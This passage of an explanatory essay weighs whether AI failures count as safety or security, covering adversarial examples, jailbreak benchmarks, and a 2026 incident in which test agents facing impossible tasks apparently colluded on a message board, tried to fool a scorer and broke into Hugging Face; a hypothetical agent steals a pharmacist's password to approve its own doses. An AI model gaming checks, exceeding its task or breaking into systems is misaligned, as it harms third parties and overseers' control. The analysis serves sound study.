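Lin gives a similar example in which a chatbot offers dangerous medical advice. The remedy is better training if the cause is biased training data, or checking and filtering inputs if somebody gave the chatbot a hidden instruction. A company that doesn't know the cause may need to start on both remedies.

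Intent is often unclear even when researchers are describing risks in general. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that Peter Slattery and colleagues collected from other researchers' lists. In the first version, from August 2024, they coded 777 risks by intent. They classed about 37% as unintentional and 35% as intentional. For the remaining quarter or so, the sources didn't clearly specify the intent. Later versions contain more than twice as many risks.

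These figures don't show how many of the risks belong to safety and how many to security. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. That would include the hospital's decision to round doses up to whole vials, although nobody attacked anything. They record separately whether a human or an AI caused the risk, so an "intentional" risk may involve no human attacker. An AI agent that breaks rules on its own is especially hard to classify, because people disagree about whether it has intentions in the relevant sense.

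The hospital can avoid some of these difficulties by recording the facts before choosing a label. In its first report on the 850-milligram dose, it could record what changed, who had access to the record, whether the checksum matched and whether the patient was hurt. It could list the cause as "unknown", send both teams, and count any injury straight away. If the investigators later find an intruder, they can add that to the report without changing the number of injured patients.

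## Placing adversarial robustness

The doctor who pasted a letter into the wrong box confused the assistant by accident. Someone who wants to confuse it can do so far more effectively by searching for inputs that it gets wrong. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps working when people deliberately choose inputs to make it fail. Some researchers treat it as part of safety and others as part of security.

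The best-known case involves an image classifier, a network that names what a picture shows. Nature's *AI is vulnerable to attack. Can it ever be used safely?* (2024) describes how Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google added a little carefully calculated noise to a photograph of a panda that a network had labelled correctly. People couldn't see the difference, but the network confidently labelled the altered picture a gibbon. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

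A much simpler classifier shows how so small a change can matter. Suppose a picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, for 32 × 32 pixels in three colours. The classifier adds half of the numbers, subtracts the other half, and answers "panda" if the total is above zero. For one photograph the total is 20. If random noise moves each number up or down by 0.01, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about

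0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.55.

An attacker who knows how the classifier works can lower every number that it adds and raise every number that it subtracts. Then nothing cancels, and the total falls by

0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 31.

The total is now −11, so the classifier no longer outputs "panda", even though each number changed no more than it did with the random noise.

### Two averages

Researchers measure how wrong an answer is with a number called a loss, L. In the simplest version, a wrong answer scores 1 and a right one scores 0, so the average loss is the error rate. If x is an input, y is the right answer and f(x) is the system's answer, then

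ordinary loss = average of L(f(x), y)

adversarial loss = average of the largest L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ no bigger than ε.

The first average takes inputs as they come. The second replaces each input with the worst one within a set distance, ε.

Suppose a classifier labels 98 out of 100 photographs correctly, but 60 of those 98 have a near-copy within distance ε that it gets wrong. Its ordinary error rate is 2% and its adversarial error rate is 62%. The ordinary rate doesn't reflect the misclassified near-copies because they almost never turn up by chance. The adversarial rate can't be lower than the ordinary one, since the adversary can always leave a photograph unchanged.

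The adversarial loss is also much harder to measure, because testers have to search for the worst near-copy. If they miss it, the system looks more robust than it is. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports that later checks found 18 proposed defences weaker than their inventors had claimed.

### Why clean tests say little about attacks

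The rule of three, which turned the supplier's 10,000 clean tests into an upper bound, assumes that the hospital's cases are like random draws from the same pool as the test cases, but an attacker doesn't choose cases at random.

Suppose a certain kind of doctored letter can make the assistant draft ten times the right dose, and that such a letter would turn up by chance once in a billion drafts. At a million drafts a year, the hospital would wait about a thousand years for one. But if somebody causes the assistant to draft from 100 such letters a year, and half of them work, the result is

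100 × 1/2 = 50 dangerous drafts a year.

The answer would be the same if the letters turned up by chance once in a trillion drafts.

If pharmacists catch 90% of these drafts and one in ten of the rest injures someone, the attacks injure one patient every two years. But those rates come from ordinary mistakes, and an attacker can aim for doses that look plausible. If pharmacists catch only half, and half of the rest injure someone, the attacks injure 12 or 13 patients a year, which is more than the board's limit of ten.

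Whether the rule of three could still work depends on who moves first, a question Gilmer and colleagues discuss. If attackers settle on a method before the supplier builds the model, their letters come from a fixed pool, and the supplier can test the assistant on a sample from it. If attackers can study the finished assistant and adapt their letters to it, there is no fixed pool, and a clean record against last year's attacks gives a bound only for those attacks.

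Attackers can also keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often attackers break models' safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. In November 2026, it put the chance of a break within one attempt at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 51%

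for the first model and about 95% for the second. Real attempts aren't independent. A safeguard that blocks one attack may block every close copy of it, but an attacker may also learn from each failure.

### The case for safety

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors place adversarial robustness within safety and say robustness research should build systems that endure "extreme, unusual, or adversarial events". Georgetown's CSET covers adversarial examples in its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, and the research nonprofit FAR.AI also treats them as a safety problem in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023).

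The main argument for this view is that an attacker may find a fault that would eventually have appeared by chance. If a letter altered by an attacker works because the assistant misreads an unusual abbreviation, an honest doctor might use the same abbreviation and cause the same error. Searching for the worst input is then just an efficient way to test for such faults.

The best evidence for this in the case of images comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They start with a linear classifier like the one that adds and subtracts. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes each of a picture's 3,072 numbers. The straight-line distance from the original to a typical noisy copy is

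0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54.

If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the distance from the original to the nearest mistake is

0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23,

because a normally distributed quantity is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average 1% of the time. The nearest mistake is therefore over 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Someone who saw only the 1% error rate might never guess that the classifier had a mistake so close by.

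Real networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues tested several on two standard collections of images. They measured how much noise produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the error nearest each image. For most images, the distance was close to what the linear formula predicts. The adversarial examples that had struck many researchers as bizarre were therefore about as close as the networks' errors in noise implied.

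Ford and colleagues also found that training a network on adversarial examples made it better at handling noise and blur, and that training it on noise made it somewhat more robust to attack. But both kinds of training made it worse at handling fog and changes in contrast. On the most severe contrast changes, an ordinary network was 86% accurate, while one trained on adversarial examples was 55% accurate.

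This is good evidence that random noise and attacks often expose the same weakness in image classifiers, but much weaker evidence that ordinary safety work will stop attackers. Suppose engineers cut the linear classifier's error rate in noise from one in 100 to one in a million. The same formula then puts the nearest mistake at a distance of 0.48 instead of 0.23. The classifier makes 10,000 times fewer errors in noise, but an attacker only has to change the picture about twice as much as before.

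It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond images, since a referral letter has no obvious equivalent of a little random noise in every pixel.

Ford and colleagues hoped that researchers who study noise and those who study attacks would work together more. Almost three years later, *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) still left out papers on attacks unless they also tested other kinds of change, and acknowledged that it might have missed useful methods as a result.

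### The case for security

Lin and colleagues count it as a security problem when an attack causes a model to misclassify its input. They put robustness to natural changes under safety, comparing it to a building's ability to withstand storms. Unlike a storm, an attacker may have a goal and adapt to defences, so a defence that works today may fail once attackers know about it.

This division affects who gets funded. Qi and colleagues note that the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded such research under a separate programme.

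Qi and colleagues also recommend judging a protective measure separately for accidents and for attacks, because one that attackers can easily get around may still prevent many accidents. They cite a 2019 study by Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, in which a defence that attackers had beaten still made a classifier much better at handling common image problems. But Ford and colleagues found that none of the beaten defences they tried helped with random noise. A supplier therefore has to test whether a failed security measure is still useful for safety.

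#### Is there a real attacker?

If adversarial examples are a security problem, attackers should have a reason to use them. Gilmer and colleagues examined the literature on defences and found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random ordinary input and may change it only slightly. They then looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an unnoticeable change, and they didn't find a convincing one.

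A common example of an adversarial attack was a stop sign subtly altered to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and works every time. People who illegally stream boxing matches do have to get past automatic detection, but they can crop the video obviously because their viewers will put up with it. Email spammers write their messages from scratch and have no reason to make them close to an ordinary email.

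Gilmer and colleagues also tested what was then the best defence for a standard set of handwritten digits. The defence had held up well against small changes to the images. When the researchers changed the background freely but left the digit readable, the classifier got every image wrong. Drawing a single random line across the image also fooled the classifier, usually within about six tries.

The criticism applies to the choice of attacker, and doesn't show that attacks are unimportant. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, adds that research on small changes can be useful basic science. Still, this research is less clearly security research than its language of attackers and defences suggests.

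Attacks on chatbots have a much stronger claim to be a security problem. People do try to get forbidden answers out of chatbots, and a forbidden request doesn't have to look almost identical to an innocent one. Defenders have not solved the problem since 2018. According to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in an opinion piece from the University of Edinburgh, better understanding of models had advanced both attacks and defences "without a clear winner".

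#### When a defence costs safety

Gilmer and colleagues warn that many defences make errors on ordinary inputs more common. Such defences make the simplest attack easier, which is to submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong.

Suppose the hospital can choose between two versions of the assistant:

| Version | Dangerous drafts per million in ordinary use | Share of attacked drafts that are dangerous |
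|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 50% |
| Hardened against attack | 200 | 10% |

With n attacked drafts a year, the standard version produces 100 + 0.5n dangerous drafts and the hardened version 200 + 0.1n. The hardened version produces fewer only if n is above 250. At 100 attacks a year, it would produce 210 dangerous drafts instead of 150. The hospital might still prefer it if the attacked drafts were much more likely to kill someone.

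Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for image classifiers, in which one defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The hospital needs the averages and an estimate of how often people will attack, whichever label it uses for robustness.

### How common the safety label is

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and counted the kinds of risk they addressed.

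| Risk | Papers | Share of all risk labels |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | 23.2% |
| Adversarial attacks | 49 | 10.3% |
| Conditions that change over time | 47 | 9.9% |

The shares are percentages of 475 labels, which outnumber the 383 papers because some papers addressed more than one risk. About 13% of the papers dealt with attacks. The three rows together account for 43% of the labels, so robustness in the broad sense is a large part of what safety researchers publish.

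The researchers' search method probably makes this share look larger. They looked for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", which would bring in many papers on robustness, but they then excluded papers whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI. Their search ended in November 2023, before most of the research on attacks against chatbots.

Test makers use both "safety" and "security" to label tests of adversarial robustness. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a "Safety Index" that includes a test of whether models still refuse under common attacks. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* uses "security" for a very similar test.

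A more useful question for the hospital is whether a bad input could also occur by chance. If it could, the safety team needs to know about it, even if an attacker found it first. If it would occur only because someone searched for it, the number of failures depends on who is searching and how hard, which the security team is better placed to estimate.

### Robust against whom

The assumption that half of all attacks succeed leaves out who is attacking. Suppose the assistant faces three attackers with different abilities:

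| Attacker | Dangerous drafts per 100 attacked |
|---|---|
| A stranger who sends one letter and never sees the result | 2 |
| A patient who sends many letters and sees each dose | 30 |
| A thief with a copy of the model, who can test letters at home | 90 |

The supplier could truthfully say that the assistant withstands 98% of attacks, or only 10%. Neither figure means much without a threat model. In the formula for adversarial loss, ε is a very simple threat model, since it limits how much the attacker may change.

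Ordinary safety claims also depend on conditions, such as which patients the hospital treats. The hospital can check its records to see whether its patients have changed, but it may not find out that an attacker has a copy of the model until after the attack.

Cisco, which sells AI security products, attacked 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with a single message and 24.7% of the time over a conversation. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 18.1% and 73.4%. Attacks on Nova Lite succeeded less often in conversations, by almost 35 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced some of these, but the results show how much a score can mislead buyers who don't know which kind of attack it covers.

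One way to account for an attacker's resources is to estimate how much a successful attack would cost. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to reliably get past the safeguards of four leading models. A safeguard that costs $10,000 to beat might stop a casual attacker but not a government. That cost can fall quickly if somebody publishes a working method.

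A success rate or a price still doesn't measure how much damage a successful attack would do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, modelled on the one security engineers use for software flaws. According to Ferreira (2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*), the scale covers what abilities the attacker gains, how broadly the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use.

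### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, a set of tests from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, puts ordinary and attacked performance side by side. Testers send a model harmful requests in plain words, then send the same requests in forms intended to get past its safeguards. They call the difference the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack.

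MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* graded 39 unnamed systems. Under attack, 35 got a lower grade than before, 29 by one grade and six by two, and no system did better than "Good".

These grades are less demanding than they sound. A system rated "Excellent" can respond unsafely to at most 0.1% of requests, but the other grades depend on a comparison with a reference system. On MLCommons' charts, "Good" covers rates from 7.7% to 23.1%, so a system could earn that grade while responding unsafely to more than a fifth of the harmful requests.

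The latest release, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026), tested eight models that anyone can download, using 264 harmful requests and eleven attacks. The attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. The table gives the overall result and four of the eleven kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Unsafe responses to plain requests | Unsafe responses under attack | Resilience gap, in points |
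|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven kinds | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The models were best at refusing plain requests about violent crimes and weapons, but their performance in these categories worsened the most under attack. A good score on plain requests therefore did not reliably predict performance under attack. The 1.56% figure is imprecise because it comes from only three unsafe responses out of 192, but the rise to 16.67% is far too large for that imprecision to explain.

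The earlier release found a gap of 19.8 points, but models haven't necessarily become more robust, because Maple and colleagues changed the models, the requests, the attacks and the method of judging responses. The average also combines very different results. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones hardly changed on average. Three of the larger models even gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, but Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which.

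The gap can be negative because the benchmark averages over a fixed set of attacks instead of taking the worst one for each request. Under the earlier definition of adversarial loss, a negative gap would be impossible, because an attacker could always send the plain request. The most effective kind of attack produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, almost twice the overall average, and a real attacker could use only that kind.

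The absolute percentages are also doubtful because other AI models judged the responses. When Maple and colleagues compared these judges with people, the judges passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the judges would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, even if every one were safe, and the benchmark reports less than half of that. The judges must have flagged a smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than in the comparison, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the results.

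The plain requests don't represent everyday use either, because they all seek something harmful and Maple and colleagues chose ones that had already drawn unsafe responses from at least two systems. The 11.08% is therefore not an estimate of how often an ordinary user gets a dangerous answer.

The hospital would learn little about its dosing assistant from a good grade on the benchmark, which left out medical advice, attacks spread over several messages, and systems that use other software. The benchmark's attacker is a user who types a single harmful request, but the hospital also has to worry about attacks contained in a patient's referral letter when an honest doctor asks for the right dose.

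## Classifying an AI agent that breaks rules on its own

So far, every attack on the hospital has needed a human attacker. Suppose the supplier turns the assistant into an agent that can open files and use other software as well as draft doses. The hospital tells it to get urgent doses approved as quickly as possible. The agent finds a pharmacist's password in an old file, logs in as her and approves its own drafts.

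The agent did what an intruder would do, although no outsider attacked the hospital and nobody at the hospital or the supplier intended this. It is harder to say whether the agent intended it, but its working notes might show that the pharmacist's check was slow and that her password offered a way around it.

This is a case of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers or users did not want it to have. Under the intent rule of Lin and colleagues, it is a safety failure if we judge by the hospital's intentions and a security failure if we judge by the agent's.

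### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind divides the risks of AI into four areas.

| Area | What happens | Main source of the danger | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user | A nurse asks for a lethal dose and uses it |
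| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI system | The agent approves its own drafts with a stolen password |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | The complexity of the world | The agent drafts a normal dose for a patient whose kidney failure nobody recorded |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems together cause harm that changing any one of them would not have prevented | Incentives and culture | Hospitals all cut pharmacists to keep up with each other, until few people can spot a bad draft |

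Shah and colleagues group risks this way because each area needs different remedies. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so a more capable system should make fewer of them, but a more capable misaligned system may only get better at pursuing the wrong aim.

They stress that the areas don't cover everything and that they overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which would combine misalignment with misuse.

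### What a system "knows"

The difference between a mistake and misalignment depends on what the system knows. Shah and colleagues define this knowledge without requiring consciousness. They call harmful behaviour misaligned if the system produced it for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake.

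Shah and colleagues note that medical staff often pass on important information by word of mouth. If a doctor mentions a patient's kidney failure in the corridor and nobody records it, an overdose by the agent is a mistake. If the kidney failure is in the record, but the agent has learned to ignore such conditions because pharmacists approve standard doses faster, the overdose is misalignment.

An investigator could look for several kinds of evidence:

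- **The agent's written reasoning.** A note saying "this patient needs less, but the standard dose will get through" would be strong evidence, though its absence would prove little.
- **A probe**, a small program that researchers train to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. Shah and colleagues count a factor as intrinsic if a probe can find it, even if the model can't put it into words. But a probe may find that the model has information without showing that the information affected the dose.
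- **A rerun with the missing fact added.** If the agent drafts the right dose once the kidney failure is in the record, the missing information probably explains the error.
- **Concealment.** If the agent drafts differently when it has reason to think a pharmacist will look, it is probably keeping track of what the pharmacist would object to.

The definition is much broader than "knowingly" suggests. Shah and colleagues count bias against minority loan applicants and a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its users as misalignment. The health-cost algorithm would probably count too, because its fault lay in its training target, although it would be odd to say it knew it was harming Black patients. In such cases, "misaligned" means roughly that the cause of the harm lies in the model or its training. For the agent with the stolen password, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether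 it recognised that it was breaking a rule and went ahead anyway.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators had to answer that question about a real attack. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at their best.

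Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant them to work alone and without the internet, but the agents found they could leave messages for each other in a shared service that supplied software. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without hacking anything. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Many therefore looked for information about the scorer, which they thought Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, using login details that people had left exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. Between July 11 and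 13, they took control of parts of those systems and copied private data and code.

OpenAI had not set up the scorer to run the check the agents expected, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first night.

OpenAI had received warnings. On June 27, its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on July 4, the company investigated further, made repairs and restarted its tests on July 7. The next day, the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI realised this only after contacting Hugging Face about exposed login details. Until then, Hugging Face had to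 deal with the intruder without being sure what it was or what it intended.

### What the investigators established

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

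The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They checked 10 to 30 of these for signs that the agents understood they were exceeding their task, and found that agents often said so. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would manipulate a real person. Across all the records, three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

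METR also looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, but the ones METR found were small tests of a technique for fooling the scorer. It found little sign that agents were trying to hide from people.

That last finding is less certain than the others. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. The evidence that some agents knew they were out of scope is stronger, because METR quotes those agents directly.

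### Three ways to classify the break-in

By **failed specification**, whether the agents malfunctioned depends on which specification we use. OpenAI had told them to use only the intended flaw, so they malfunctioned if their instructions are the specification. But OpenAI found that it had rewarded similar behaviour in training. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and earned a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal research model that led the attack. If the rewards are the specification, the agents did what they had learned to do, and the specification was flawed.

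The impossible tasks were another flaw. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(93 ÷ 198) / (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

The June 27 warning also makes part of the incident look like a known fault left in place. But OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how important the message board was, and its account doesn't suggest that anyone expected an attack on another company.

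Classifying the break-in **by intent** depends on whose intentions count. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended", which would make it a safety failure under Lin and colleagues' rule. But the agents searched for a way into Hugging Face, found one and shared it, so judged by their aims, the break-in was a deliberate attack and a security failure. If the test is malice instead, the agents seem to have been aiming for a passing score rather than damage.

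Under Google DeepMind's risk categories, this was mainly misalignment. It also resembled a structural risk, because hundreds of agents encouraged each other. But about 95% of them ran on the same internal research model, so aligning that model better would probably have prevented most of the attack.

**Classified by the policy breached**, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and entering Hugging Face's systems without permission were both security failures by the agents, regardless of what anyone intended.

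This approach still requires somebody to have written a policy. Singhal points out that the same behaviour can be "rogue" under one policy and permitted under another. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had also accessed Australian and US government databases. Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that OpenAI doesn't appear to have forbidden them to hack outside servers. If so, the agents may have broken the governments' rules without breaking OpenAI's.

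A similar incident at Anthropic shows why it helps to ask about all three. *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* (Sancho, 2026) reports that a configuration error gave Anthropic's models access to real systems during a test, and that the models mistook these systems for part of the exercise and broke into them.

| Question | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
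| Did they depart from their instructions? | Yes | Apparently not as they understood them |
| Did they know they were exceeding the task? | Many did | Apparently not |
| Did they enter other people's systems without permission? | Yes | Yes |
| Closest of Google DeepMind's areas | Misalignment | Mistake |

The two incidents differ in what the models knew, although they look alike if we consider only the breached policies. Telling Anthropic's models that the systems were real might have stopped them, whereas many of OpenAI's agents already knew they were going too far.

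Investigators can also describe what an agent did without deciding what it intended. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into a system, breaking out of one, escaping fully and infiltrating an organisation as an insider. Sourbut considers the last two still hypothetical. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and then into Hugging Face.

### Alignment crisis or poor security

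In the TIME report *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, Booth (2026) describes a clash between the two communities over how to keep AI under control and who decides whether it is safe. Their concerns have long differed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Frontier* reports that when an open letter called for a pause in giant AI experiments, many cybersecurity specialists were more concerned about the security of AI companies and their models, and about how hackers and defenders would use AI.

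Differences in vocabulary may explain part of the gap. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* gives a first-hand account of trying to sell AI security services to organisations, most of which had little interest in long-term safety. They did care about privacy, regulation and their reputations, and these concerns often involved the same underlying problem.

#### A crisis of alignment

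Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that many AI safety researchers see the incidents as a crisis of alignment. The safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, which would make alignment harder and future incidents more damaging.

The break-in gives them good evidence. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% joined in. The behaviour had also appeared earlier, outside hacking tests. In May, an agent that couldn't get a protein database file during training left a note asking other agents to upload it.

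The best reply is that the agents worked under unusual conditions, with impossible tasks, a great deal of time and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it gives customers could reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, but the result is a reason not to assume that every copy of a model will behave as these agents did. Still, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven attackers out of 700, and a few agents made the discoveries that gave access to Hugging Face.

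#### A failure of ordinary security

Kapoor and Narayanan report that most cybersecurity practitioners blame companies for skipping basic precautions. Sancho, who works for the security company TrendAI, writes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models pursued the goals they had been given without developing malicious intent, and that the environments around them failed. The executives in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) conclude that businesses can't assume an AI provider's built-in safeguards will be enough. Some of them sell security products, but OpenAI's handling of the June warning supports their criticism.

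Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. If a nurse steals morphine from an unlocked medicine cupboard, the hospital has a problem with the nurse as well as the lock. It is also not quite right to say that OpenAI's agents pursued the goal they were given, because their instructions ruled out other methods. Installing every available update would not have been enough, because the software's makers did not know about some of the flaws the agents used.

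The hospital would still have its morphine if either the lock had held or the nurse had been honest. Similarly, either better security or better alignment could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, so finding one failure doesn't rule out the other.

#### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate, and they see the incidents as primarily a security problem. But they don't think companies can solve it just by applying 30-year-old methods, because securing AI agents is still a subject of research. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also think extra investment will do more good in control, which limits what agents can do, than in alignment.

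They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. But they are reassured that the agents' behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

The strongest objection is that we only know about the agents that people noticed, so any that hid their actions well would be missing from the evidence. METR found no such case, but it couldn't rule out subtler tampering in the records it had. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it. If companies don't, it will matter more whether the agents try to break out. Kapoor and Narayanan may still be right about where to spend additional money, but we can't tell from the Hugging Face incident alone,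 since either kind of investment might have prevented it.

### Intentions and responsibility

Some critics object to any talk of what the agents wanted. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, and Higgins argues that it lets companies like OpenAI avoid responsibility.

Singhal extends this objection, arguing that a model's judgment partly belongs to the people who produce its data, rank its outputs and write its rules. Calling the model rogue therefore blames the machine for something that people failed to foresee. Singhal compares this with what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where a human operator takes the blame for an automated system that the operator barely controlled. Here, blaming the machine protects the people behind it.

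The statement "The agents hacked Hugging Face" leaves out that OpenAI rewarded similar behaviour in training, gave the agents impossible tasks and let the tests continue after the June warning.

But describing a system's aims and beliefs also helps people predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the "intentional stance". For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules.

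The agents' behaviour is very hard to understand without such assumptions. They could already calculate the flags, yet they spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, which makes sense if they wanted to pass and believed that the scorer would read their records. Agents with that goal and belief would also be expected to warn newcomers not to look at a calculated flag, and some did. If the assumptions are right, telling the agents the truth about the scorer might have ended the search, which researchers could test. None of this requires the agents to have feelings. Even Sancho, who denies that the models had malicious intent, writes that OpenAI's model apparently recognised the boundary and "treated it as an obstacle".

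Explaining an AI agent's behavior by its aims need not excuse anyone. A vet can say that a dog bit a child because it was guarding its food, and a court can still hold the owner responsible. Singhal accepts that a model can be a cause of what happens without being the only cause.

The hospital's report on the stolen password should therefore cover both the agent and the people involved. It could record that the agent used a pharmacist's login to avoid her check, that the hospital had told it to get approvals quickly, and that someone had left the password in a file.

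## How laws and institutions use the two labels

Somebody has to receive the hospital's report on the stolen password, and the label on the report helps to decide who.

Suppose the hospital is in the European Union, where the dosing assistant would probably count as a medical device, and an overdose has put a patient in intensive care. If the staff file the case under safety, it goes to the hospital's clinical risk team and the supplier. The supplier must report an unexpected and serious decline in a patient's health to the device authority within ten days. If the staff file it under security, it goes to the IT security team. For a significant incident, the hospital must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive.

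The two teams also run different tests. The clinical team would give the assistant more patients like this one and count the bad drafts. The security team would check the login records and perhaps hire someone to try to break in. If an intruder changed the dose, the clinical team could test for weeks and find nothing wrong.

The laws don't follow the everyday labels exactly. NIS2 treats any event that compromises stored data as an incident, so a power surge that changed a stored dose could be a cybersecurity incident even without an attacker. The device rules exempt side effects from individual reporting if the supplier expected, documented and quantified them in advance, unless they become more frequent or more severe. If the authority accepted the dialysis patients' overdoses as such a side effect, the supplier would include them in its statistics but not report them individually.

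### Britain's institute

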